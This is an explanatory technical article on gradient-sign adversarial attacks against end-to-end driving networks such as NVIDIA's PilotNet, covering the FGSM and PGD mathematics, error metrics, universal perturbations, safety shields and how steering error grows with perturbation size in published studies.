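# Gradient-sign attacks on end-to-end driving policies, and whether safety shields restore accuracy

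## What are a driving regressor, a gradient-sign attack and a safety shield?

An end-to-end driving policy is a learned model that maps sensor input, here camera images, directly to driving commands or a planned path. Self-driving systems more commonly use separate modules to find the objects around the car, predict how they will move, plan a path past them and control the wheels. An end-to-end policy replaces most or all of these modules with one neural network trained on examples of driving. If its output is a continuous number, such as a steering angle, the policy is a driving regressor, because "regression" is the statistical term for predicting a quantity rather than picking a label from a fixed list, as a classifier does.

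A gradient-sign attack slightly alters the camera image before it reaches the regressor, so that the regressor outputs a wrong number. A safety shield operates between the regressor's output and the wheels.

### From camera image to steering command

The usual target in attack experiments is a design from the chip maker NVIDIA. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, recorded about 72 hours of human driving and paired single video frames with the driver's steering at that moment. They trained a convolutional network to produce the steering from the frame. This kind of network slides small filters across an image to pick out patterns. Theirs has nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers, and three fully connected layers that reduce the result to a single value. The engineers first called the system DAVE-2 and had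 renamed it PilotNet by the time of *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017).

NVIDIA's output value was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The inverse avoids an infinite value on a straight road and passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). Researchers who attack PilotNet build and train their own versions, with their own output scales. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) uses an input image 160 pixels high and 320 wide with three colour channels, or 153,600 values, and outputs one steering number between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Outputs on the clean images stay within that range, but the last layer doesn't enforce it, so an attack can push the output beyond it. NVIDIA's original had about 250,000 adjustable weights, while the layers listed in *Adversarial Driving* add up to about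 2.9 million, so a result for "the NVIDIA model" is a result for only one version of it.

The network learns to copy human steering. For each frame, the training program squares the difference between the network's output and the human's steering, then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these squared errors. The engineers never labelled lane markings or road edges, and the training error has no term for collisions. Good drivers seldom drift out of lane, so their driving provides few examples of how to get back. To supply more, Bojarski and colleagues added artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

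NVIDIA later stopped using a single steering angle as PilotNet's output. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same angle takes different cars along different paths, depending on the vehicle, the road surface and its slope. An angle for the present instant also doesn't show where the car is heading next, and it is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. The newer PilotNet outputs a trajectory of points ahead of the car, which an independent controller follows. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes planned trajectories as the dominant output in current research.

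*AutoE2E* (2026), from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, presents a recent open-source example. Its model takes six camera views at eight moments spread over 3.5 seconds, a detailed map, the chosen route and the car's own recent motion. It returns an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, or 128 numbers compared with PilotNet's one. It is still a regressor because it gives one definite output per input. Planners that output a probability distribution over many possible paths fit the term less neatly. The single steering number remains the easiest case to analyse because an attacker can only raise or lower it.

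### The perturbation, its size and the attacker's access

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too faint for a person to notice, calculated to make a model's output wrong. The gradient-sign attack, or fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes this change in one step from the gradient, which lists how strongly and in which direction each pixel value affects the quantity the attacker wants to increase. FGSM adds or subtracts the same small amount at every pixel, depending on the sign of the gradient there. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

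The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change allowed at any pixel. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but much software rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, and papers quote ε on either scale. An ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale. Wu and colleagues test values from 0.1 to 8, which make sense only on the 0–255 scale. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, which is about 2.55 on the 0–255 scale.

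Wu and colleagues write their limit of 0.03 as an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the image. But a change of 8/255 (about 0.03) at each of 153,600 values has an L2 norm of about 12, some four hundred times their stated limit. Their attack adds or subtracts ε at every pixel, so they must mean a per-pixel limit.

An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows about the model as well as on ε. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which the plain gradient-sign attack requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. The attacker may then train a substitute model on those outputs, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and try the same perturbation on the real target. Deng and colleagues compared white-box and black-box access using five attacks on three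 driving models. With white-box access, four of the attacks succeeded on 98% of images on average, and the fifth, a repeated gradient-sign attack, succeeded on 36%. With black-box access, the average over all the attacks fell to 4%. The 36% comes from a mild setting, five steps at an ε of 0.01, so it is a poor guide to how well stronger versions of the attack can do.

An attacker who knows the model must also be able to alter its input. Wu and colleagues inserted their perturbations into the software channel that carries images from the camera to the network. This requires the attacker to already have access to the vehicle's computer, which is a strong assumption. White-box results of this kind measure how badly a model can fail, but they don't measure how likely such an attack is on a real road.

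### How wrong is the output?

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted label, such as when a handwritten 3 is classified as a 7. A regressor outputs a number instead, and almost any disturbance changes that number by some amount. Wu and colleagues give the example of a steering value that changes from 1.00 to 0.99, which would make no noticeable difference to the driving. Someone therefore has to decide how large a deviation counts as a successful attack.

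Deng and colleagues set that threshold at 0.3 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, so the success rate is the share of images on which the attack moves the output by more than 0.3. They chose 0.3 partly because a sustained deviation of that size can carry a car well off its path. The typical error of their three models on clean images was about 0.1, roughly a third of the threshold. Because the threshold is a hard cutoff, an attack that moved every output by 0.29 would have a success rate of zero. Wu and colleagues use a looser test, in which an attack must disturb the output more than random noise of the same strength does.

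Two averages avoid the cliff edge. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, whatever its direction. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each error before averaging:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|  MSE = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the output on image i, yᵢ is the reference value, and N is the number of images. Squaring gives large errors more weight. The same attack can look weak or strong depending on which metric a paper reports. An error of 0.1 on each of four frames gives an MAE of 0.1, an MSE of 0.01 and, at a threshold of 0.3, a success rate of 0%. An error of 0.4 on one frame and none on the other three gives the same MAE, but an MSE of 0.04 and a success rate of 25%.

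The measured error also depends on the reference value. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measure error against an expert driver's action. Wu and colleagues attack a car while it is driving itself, so they have no human action to compare with and use the model's output on the clean image instead. The two references can give different errors. Suppose the human steered 0.10, the model outputs 0.00 on the clean image, and the attack changes its output to 0.10. The steering error is then 0.10 against the clean output and zero against the human action. Wu and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a model far from human driving would be dangerous even without an attack. That is reasonable for large deviations but less so for small ones.

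### Recorded images and live driving

An open-loop test runs the model on recorded images, so the model's output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, and each command changes the next image.

NVIDIA's first simulator shows the difference. It started from video of a human-driven car and gave the first frame to the network. It fed the resulting steering command into a model of the vehicle's motion, calculated the car's new position, and warped the next video frame to approximate the view from there, then repeated the cycle. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave a score of 90% autonomy.

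Low error in an open-loop test is weak evidence of good driving. Codevilla and colleagues trained many steering models and let them drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. One explanation they offer is the timing of the errors. Errors that alternate between left and right make the car wobble slightly, while errors that persist in one direction take it off the road, even if the average error is no larger. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison over more towns and more kinds of driving failure and found an even weaker link between prediction error and driving performance.

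The pattern persists among newer planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the path errors of seven planners with their closed-loop driving scores and found a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that the more accurate planner always drove better. A sample of seven could easily miss a moderate relationship, so the result suggests that path error is an unreliable predictor of driving score, not that the two are unrelated. *AutoE2E* provides one example. Its baseline version had an average path error of 0.85 metres over three seconds in an open-loop test, but in a first closed-loop trial it left the road in four of five scenes, between 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after taking control. The developers traced the failure to the model's dependence on its own recent turning motion, which recorded driving had not exposed.

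Closed-loop simulators also have faults. In 2019, NVIDIA's networks kept improving in this kind of warped-video simulator while their driving on real roads became less stable. The engineers eventually found that the networks had learned to use image distortions from the warping to steer, some too subtle for people to see.

### What a shield checks

A safety shield is a layer after the policy that checks each command against a safety rule and replaces any command that breaks the rule. For example, if the policy outputs a lane change while another car is alongside, the shield replaces it with a command that keeps the car in its lane.

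The safe set is the set of commands that a shield allows at a given moment, based on its own estimate of the situation. How easily the shield can check a policy's output depends on the type of output. Guan and colleagues point out that software can test a planned path for collisions and for leaving the drivable area before the car follows it, while a steering or throttle command is harder to constrain.

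Being in the safe set is a weaker requirement than being correct, so a command can be safe and still wrong. For example, when Wang and colleagues compared eight planners without an attacker, SafeDrive had the best open-loop scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. They attributed this to excessive caution, which led to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time.

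Under attack, a shield can keep the car safe without restoring accuracy in two ways. First, the perturbed image may make the policy carry straight on when the route takes the next exit. If the road ahead is clear, the shield does not intervene, and the car misses its exit. Second, the shield may correct the steering only partly. Suppose that the correct steering value is 0.10, the attack changes it to 0.60, and anything above 0.25 would take the car out of its lane. A shield that cuts the command to 0.25 prevents the crash, but restoring accuracy would mean bringing it close to 0.10. The remaining error of 0.15 is below Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, so the attack counts as a failure even though the steering value is still two and a half times what it should be.

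## How does the attack move a steering output?

A driving regressor's steering value depends on every pixel in the image, but most pixels affect it only slightly. The gradient-sign attack makes all these slight effects push the steering value in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers. It also works on a model that outputs a number, provided the attacker changes the quantity that the attack increases.

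### From pixel gradients to a steering shift

The attack is one line of arithmetic:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the clean image, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is the attacked image. J is a loss that depends on the model's weights θ, the image x and the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each pixel value. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.

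Training uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers, to find how the loss depends on the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to find how the loss depends on the image. This takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, and Wu and colleagues could attack in real time without a graphics card.

To see what the step does to a steering value, let f(x) be the regressor's output, g the gradient of that output with respect to the image, and d the number of pixel values. For a small change δ to the image,

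f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a straight-line function of the pixels near x. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. With every δᵢ confined between −ε and ε, the largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|. The attacker reaches it by adding ε where gᵢ is positive and subtracting ε where gᵢ is negative, which is the gradient-sign step. The total is

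largest shift ≈ ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is shorthand for the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

If an image has three values with gradients of 0.003, −0.002 and 0.0001, and ε is 2, the attack changes the values by +2, −2 and +2. The output rises by 0.006 + 0.004 + 0.0002 = 0.0102. The third value contributes almost nothing, but leaving it unchanged wouldn't let the attacker change the others more, because the limit applies to each value separately. An L2 limit applies to the whole image, so the attacker would concentrate the change on the sensitive pixels. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) gives the change as ε·sign(g) under a per-pixel limit and εg/‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit, where g is the gradient.

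The formula is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values and converts the total into a probability. Their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones, at an ε of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from largely linear parts to make them easier to train.

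### Choosing what to increase

In the original method J is the cost used in training. For a driving regressor that would be the squared error (f(x) − y)², whose gradient is

∇ₓJ = 2(f(x) − y) · g

The factor 2(f(x) − y) is the same for every pixel, so it can only reverse all the signs together or set every entry to zero. If y is the human driver's steering, the attack pushes the output further in the direction of its existing error. For example, if the human steered 0.10, the attack pushes right when the model outputs 0.12 and left when it outputs 0.08. Small errors on unattacked images can change direction from frame to frame, so the attack might too, and lose much of its effect on the car's path.

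If y is the model's own output on the clean image, the attack fails with squared error as the loss. At that image f(x) − y is zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero and the formula returns the image unchanged.

Miyato and colleagues ran into the same obstacle while training classifiers to give stable outputs. They measured how far a perturbation moved the model's output distribution, and the gradient of that measure is always zero when the perturbation is zero. They therefore move the image by a tiny random amount r and compute the gradient there. For a regressor with one output, the squared error near the clean image is roughly (g·r)², where g·r is the sum of the products gᵢrᵢ. Its gradient is 2(g·r)g. The random start therefore recovers g, but multiplied by a number that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the attack would turn the car left or right at random.

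Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the error. They set J to the model's steering output, J = y, or to its negative, J = −y. The gradient is then g or −g, which doesn't vanish at the clean image. Positive values steer right, so J = y pushes the car right and J = −y pushes it left. The attacker needs no human steering value and keeps the same direction from one frame to the next. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), an earlier paper on visible patterns in a driving simulator, defines its objective in the same way. The attacker maximises the sum of the steering angles over all frames in which the pattern is in view to send the car right, and minimises that sum to send it left.

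An attacker can also keep the clean output as the reference, provided that the loss has a direction built in. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, minimise

L = (1/β) · exp(−s · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) / β)

where s is +1 for an attack to the right and −1 for one to the left, and β controls how sharply the loss falls. At δ = 0 the gradient is −(s/β²)g. This is not zero, and a single sign step that lowers L is identical to the step from J = y or J = −y.

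A loss built on the absolute deviation is the same for left and right deviations of equal size. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, subtract the absolute deviation from a desired minimum and minimise the result. The gradient of the absolute deviation is undefined at the clean image, where the deviation is zero. They could still use this loss because they were training a network to add fog to the image, and a foggy image already differs from the clean one.

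### Why random noise does so little

The random noise with which Wu and colleagues compare their attack adds or subtracts ε at every pixel value with a randomly chosen sign.

The input image has d = 153,600 values. Suppose all gradient entries have the same absolute size g. The gradient-sign step changes each value by ε, with signs chosen so that every change pushes the output the same way, and the output shifts by εdg. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, leaving a typical shift (standard deviation) of εg√d, where √d is about 392. If g is 0.000003 and ε is 1 on the 0–255 scale, the gradient-sign step moves the steering by 0.46, while random noise typically moves it by about 0.0012.

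Wu and colleagues report mean absolute shifts, which calls for a small correction. A sum of very many random signs follows a bell curve, and the average absolute value of such a quantity is about 0.80 of its standard deviation. The ratio of the two mean absolute shifts is therefore

εdg / (0.80 · εg√d) = √d / 0.80 ≈ 490

This is the highest ratio a linear model can reach, because the attack's advantage over random noise is greatest when the gradients are equal. At the opposite extreme, if only one pixel value affected the steering, random noise would move the output exactly as far as the attack, and the ratio would be 1.

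Averaged over 800 attacks at ε = 1, the attack moved the steering by 0.478 and the noise moved it by 0.002, a ratio of about 239. This ratio is roughly half the limit, which is consistent with a linear model with uneven gradients. A model in which about 36,000 of the 153,600 values had equal gradients and the rest had zero gradient would give the same ratio.

At ε = 0.1 the ratio is about 724, which is above the limit for a linear model. The noise figure used to calculate it, 0.0002, has only one significant digit, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 580 to 970, but even 580 is too high. The ratio also changes between the two settings, whereas in a linear model both shifts grow in proportion to ε and their ratio stays the same. The linear account is therefore incomplete. Differences between the images may explain part of the excess, since a car under attack can drift to places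 that a car with noisy images never reaches, and the network's gradients may be different there.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for the attack in training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign examples. A version trained on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%. Zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction, so the training noise rarely resembled the attack.

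Goodfellow and colleagues describe the term εdg as growing in proportion to d if the average weight size stays fixed, so an image with four times as many pixels would make the attack four times as strong. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard networks, before training begins, ‖g‖₁ grows only as the square root of d. The individual entries of g then shrink as the image grows, so four times the pixels would only double the attack's effect. Training could change this relation.

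### Where the straight-line estimate fails

Many image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network is exactly linear and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient changes.

Suppose a unit has z = 0.4 on the clean image, and the attack lowers z by 0.2 for each unit of ε. The unit's output falls steadily until ε = 2 and then stays at zero, but the first-order formula includes a further fall. A unit with z = −0.4 adds nothing to the gradient at the clean image, so the formula leaves it out. If the attack raises its z by 0.2 for each unit of ε, the unit switches on at ε = 2 and begins to increase or reduce the steering shift. The true shift can therefore be smaller or larger than ε‖g‖₁.

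Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point where a network switches between linear regions along a straight line between two images. In several image networks, they found that lines in the gradient-sign direction crossed more regions than lines in random directions. This counts against the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, which assumes that networks behave almost linearly along the path of the attack. The first-order formula may still be a good estimate, because the number of crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes, and a path can cross many regions whose gradients are nearly the same.

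The limits of the pixel range can also keep the shift below ε‖g‖₁. At an ε of 8, a pixel value of 250 with a positive gradient can rise by only 5, and a value of 255 can't rise at all. The shift shrinks by |gᵢ| times the missing change at each such pixel, so an overexposed sky or a black shadow reduces it. Rounding can erase very small perturbations. If software rounds the attacked image back to whole numbers, any change below 0.5 disappears, so an ε of 0.1 has an effect only on images stored with decimals. By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image to change the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

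Some regressors also limit their output to a fixed range, for example with tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and 1. If f = tanh(z), the gradient of f is (1 − f²) times the gradient of z. This factor is 1 when the output is 0 and only 0.19 when the output is 0.9, so an attack that pushes a hard right turn further right has little effect. The factor doesn't change the sign of any pixel's gradient, so the attacker would compute the same perturbation with or without tanh. The network that Wu and colleagues attacked had no such limit, and some of its outputs went beyond the steering range at ε values of 4 and 8.

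### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent deals with changing gradients by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, write the update in its usual form, which in the notation used here is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The attack starts from the clean image, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. In practice, attackers also keep every value inside the valid pixel range. *Off the Rails* (2026), which attacks recent end-to-end planners, uses an ε of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 iterations. Four steps in the same direction take a pixel to its limit, and the other sixteen let the attack reverse direction on any pixel whose gradient changes sign.

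On a linear regressor, PGD's repeated steps would produce the same image as FGSM's single step, because the gradient would be the same at every step and each pixel would move to its limit and stay there. Any advantage of PGD over FGSM at the same ε therefore comes from the non-linear part of the model.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel found PGD much stronger than FGSM, but they attacked an object detector, not a regressor. On clean images from a small robot car, 73% of the objects the detector reported were correct (its precision), and it found 68% of the objects present (its recall). At an ε of 0.04 on the 0–1 scale, FGSM lowered precision to 38% and recall to 46%, while ten steps of PGD lowered them to 22% and 15%. A detector has many outputs and a complicated loss, so the gap between the two attacks could be much narrower for a single steering output.

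### One perturbation for many images

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each frame. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern δ that changes the steering output by more than a chosen threshold on most images in a given set, while changing no pixel by more than ε.

To first order, a fixed pattern δ shifts the steering output on image n by the dot product of δ and that image's gradient, so the average shift over all images depends only on δ and the average gradient ḡ. The best fixed pattern is ε·sign(ḡ), which gives an average shift of ε‖ḡ‖₁. If a pixel's gradient is +0.002 in one frame and −0.002 in another, the two cancel in ḡ, but an attack computed separately for each frame shifts the output by 0.002ε through that pixel in both frames. In this approximation, the universal perturbation therefore never produces a larger average shift than the frame-by-frame attack, and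 it matches that attack only if each pixel's gradient has the same sign in every frame.

Wu and colleagues built their universal perturbation by adjusting a pattern on each image in a set until the output moved in the desired direction. They made the adjustments with a combination of PGD and DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label. At ε = 1, the pattern moved the steering by 0.111 on average, less than a quarter of the frame-by-frame figure. The effect stopped growing above an ε of 2, which Wu and colleagues attribute to poor generalisation, since a stronger pattern raises the output on some images and lowers it on others.

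Zhang and colleagues instead add up their exponential loss over all the frames of a driving clip and reduce the sum over 250 passes through the clip. They update the pattern with the gradient itself, not just its sign, so sensitive pixels change faster, and they clip the pattern to an ε of 2 or 5 on the 0–255 scale. Because of the exponential, a frame whose output has moved β units in the desired direction counts for only 37% as much in the next update, which gives more weight to frames that have barely moved. The average steering deviation ranged from 3.54° on one of their three target models to 29.2° on another. But each pattern is "universal" only across the frames of a single clip, which has 15 to 66 frames and shows one scene. The gradients would conflict far more for a pattern meant to work on all roads.

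Their pattern also targets steering and acceleration together, which creates a similar conflict within each image. A pixel may need to become brighter to turn the car right and darker to speed it up. The attacker has to weight the two outputs, and the sign of the weighted sum of their gradients determines whether the pixel gets brighter or darker. To first order, neither output can then move further than it would under an attack aimed at it alone. If a planner returns a whole trajectory, the attacker must likewise first reduce its many numbers to one, such as the sideways position of the last point.

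## How does the error grow with the size of the perturbation?

Under the first-order formula, ε‖g‖₁, doubling ε doubles the steering error. Measured errors mostly grow more slowly, and a similar ε can turn one network's steering most of the way to full lock but change another's by only one degree. The studies that vary ε date from 2021 and 2022 and test fairly small steering networks. The studies from 2025 and 2026 attack newer systems but test each model at only one setting.

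### Growth with ε

Wu and colleagues trained their version of NVIDIA's network on about 8,000 images of human driving in Udacity's simulator. They ran the attack at five values of ε and averaged the results over 800 attacks. Each deviation is the absolute difference between the network's steering outputs on the attacked and clean versions of the same frame, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| ε (0–255 scale) | Gradient-sign attack | Universal perturbation | Random noise |
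|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1448 | 0.0373 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.4779 | 0.1109 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.7329 | 0.1294 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 1.4895 | 0.1131 | 0.0150 |
| 8 | 2.4469 | 0.1275 | 0.0278 |

The deviation under the gradient-sign attack grows less than proportionally, rising about 17-fold as ε rises 80-fold from 0.1 to 8. Most of the shortfall from proportional growth occurs below ε = 1. The deviation rises only 3.3-fold as ε rises tenfold from 0.1 to 1, then 5.1-fold as ε rises eightfold from 1 to 8. A plausible reason is that larger perturbations switch some of the ReLUs on or off, so the pixel changes no longer all shift the output in the same direction. Above ε = 1 the deviation again grows roughly linearly, but by about 0.28 per unit of ε, compared with 1.45 at the start.

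On this scale, a deviation of 1 is the difference between steering straight ahead and full lock. The average deviation under attack exceeds 1 at ε = 4, and at ε = 8 it exceeds 2, the whole range from full left to full right. A car can't turn its wheels past full lock, so the last rows of the table overstate how much worse the driving could become.

The effect of random noise grows 14-fold from ε = 1 to ε = 8, faster than ε itself, and the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's falls from 239 to 88. ReLUs may explain the extra growth. A unit just below its switching point outputs zero on the clean image. Noise that lowers the unit's input changes nothing, while noise that raises it far enough switches the unit on, so the two no longer cancel. Larger noise switches on more units. Even so, noise at ε = 8 moves the steering less than a fifth as far as the attack does at ε = 0.1.

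The noise figures also confirm that pixels run from 0 to 255, a scale Wu and colleagues never state. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, adding or subtracting 1 at random would push every value to black or white, or beyond, erasing the road. The steering would then be very unlikely to stay within 0.002 of its clean value. On the 0 to 255 scale, the largest ε in the table matches the paper's limit of 8/255.

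The curve doesn't isolate the effect of ε, because the car that Wu and colleagues attacked left the road within seconds. At a high ε, more of the frames may show places that the network never saw in training. Testing every ε on the same recorded images would remove this problem.

Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, used recorded images and found a much flatter curve. Their main target was ResNet32, a network with about 21 million weights that they trained on some 97,000 images. They report the mean squared error against the recorded steering angle. The square root of that figure, which gives a typical error, was 0.23 radians (13°) on clean images, 0.46 at ε = 0.01 and 0.58 at ε = 3. The error under attack rose by only a quarter while ε rose 300-fold. The error rose more steeply for ResNet26, a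 smaller network that they trained on about 10,800 simulator images. Between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7, its typical error rose from 0.50 to 0.76 radians, a slightly larger proportion than the rise in ε.

These values of ε are hard to interpret because the paper gives no pixel scale and neither of the usual ones fits. On the 0–1 scale, an ε of 3 would be three times the full range. On the 0–255 scale, an ε of 0.01 would be a hundredth of one brightness level, yet it doubled the error of ResNet32. ε may instead refer to standardised pixel values, which many image networks use and which are calculated by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Either way, the results cannot be plotted on the same ε axis as those of Wu and colleagues.

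### Errors at a single setting

Deng and colleagues tested one gradient-sign setting, an ε of 2.55 on the 0–255 scale with five steps, on real road images from Udacity's public dataset. They counted the attack as successful if it moved the steering by more than 0.3, which it did on an average of 36% of images. The rate was 59.2% for a network called Epoch, 31.8% for the NVIDIA design and 16.2% for VGG16, an image classifier that they converted to output steering. They suggest that more complex networks resist the attack better. VGG16, the largest of the three at 68 million weights, fits that pattern. Epoch does not, because the attack succeeded on it almost twice as often as on their NVIDIA network, even though Epoch has 34 million weights and the NVIDIA network has 6 million.

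The other four attacks succeeded on 91% to 100% of images for every network, including VGG16, but under looser limits. Two of them train a generator network, AdvGAN, to produce the perturbation. Deng and colleagues let it change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, thirty times the ε of the gradient-sign attack. The other two optimise the perturbation over up to 100 steps, with no fixed limit per pixel. On one example image, the gradient-sign attack moved Epoch's output by 0.07, while the others moved it by 0.31 to 0.72.

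The black-box success rate of about 4% is a poor guide to gradient-sign attacks because Deng and colleagues tested only the two AdvGAN attacks and a universal perturbation. They left out the gradient-sign attack because it needs the model's gradients for each new frame. The 4% is also an average of uneven results. A universal perturbation built on VGG16 succeeded on 30.0% of images against the NVIDIA design, while no other pairing exceeded 10%.

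Reporting squared error can make a modest effect look large. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) tested a version of Epoch with an optimised attack that trades the squared steering error against the L2 norm of the perturbation. On 100 images, the squared error against the recorded steering rose by a median factor of 2.4 and a maximum of 69. A 69-fold rise in squared error is about an eightfold rise in the error itself. The largest squared error they report under attack is 0.014, which is an error of about 3° on a steering scale where 1 stands for 25°.

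Their perturbations were also very small. On 90% of the images, the L2 norm was below 0.57 on the 0–1 scale. A perturbation with a norm of 0.57, spread evenly over the 49,152 values in each image, would change each one by about 0.7 of a brightness level out of 255. The median perturbation was less than a tenth as large, so rounding the images back to whole brightness levels could erase much of it.

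An attacker may also control only part of the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Supercombo, the end-to-end network in comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, OpenPilot. The attacks targeted the network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead and changed only the region of the image around that car. When the car was within 20 metres, a gradient-sign attack raised the estimate by 18.3 metres on average, enough to make a car 15 metres ahead appear about 33 metres away. When the car was between 20 and 80 metres away, the attack raised the estimate by 3.9 to 4.7 metres on average.

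Chen and colleagues attribute the larger error at close range to area, since a nearby car fills more of the image. The first-order formula is consistent with this, because a larger region adds more terms to ‖g‖₁. But area can't be the whole explanation, because the average error was slightly larger at 60 to 80 metres (4.65 metres) than at 20 to 40 metres (4.25 metres), even though a car at 70 metres covers less than a fifth of the area it covers at 30 metres. The network's output may be more sensitive to each pixel of a distant car.

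Random noise changed the distance estimate by only 0.30 metres at close range and by less at longer range. Chen and colleagues averaged signed errors rather than absolute deviations like those in the table above, so overestimates and underestimates cancel and the figures probably understate the noise's effect. They also give no ε, so their results show how the error varies with distance but not how it grows with the strength of the attack.

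### One step compared with many

Repeating the gradient-sign step at the same ε does not increase the error of a linear model with a single steering output. Several studies nonetheless report that repetition greatly increases the error.

Zhang and colleagues report the largest gap between FGSM and a repeated attack. Their preprint went online in 2026, but the manuscript dates from 2023, and the networks it attacks date from 2019 and 2022. At an ε of 2 on the 0–255 scale, FGSM moved the steering to the right by an average of 1.00° on CILRS and 0.71° on CILR, two networks from the CARLA simulator. Their own repeated attack, UniAda, moved it by 29.2° and 25.6°. On MotionTransformer, which they tested on real videos at an ε of 5, the averages were 1.10° for FGSM and 3.54° for UniAda. On CILRS, FGSM moved the steering by more than 3.5° in 4% of frames, compared with 96% for UniAda.

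UniAda differs from FGSM in several ways, so a simpler variant called UniEqual gives a cleaner comparison. UniEqual uses the same ε as FGSM and the same loss, which weights steering and acceleration equally, but it takes many small steps. It must also use one fixed pattern for a whole clip, while FGSM computes a new perturbation for each frame. To a first-order approximation, the fixed pattern should do no better than FGSM. Yet on CILRS, UniEqual moved the steering by 22.2° and raised the speed by 21.9 km/h, while FGSM achieved 1.00° and 10.8 km/h. UniEqual's larger effect on both outputs shows that the first-order approximation fails badly for this network.

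FGSM produced about half of UniEqual's speed error but less than a twentieth of its steering error, which suggests that the speed target mostly determined the direction of its single step. In one clip that Zhang and colleagues traced through the attack, the acceleration error rose first while the steering barely changed. If the pixel gradients for acceleration are larger at the clean image, they determine most of the signs, and FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot correct this. In a repeated attack, the exponential loss gives less weight to an output that has already moved far, so later steps can act more on steering.

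Another result conflicts with the first-order account. When Zhang and colleagues attacked only steering on CILRS, they reached 23.7°, less than the 29.2° of the joint attack. The first-order account implies that attacking two outputs together can't move either one further than attacking it alone. The network may respond non-linearly to the combined perturbation, or the steering-only search may have stopped before finding the best perturbation.

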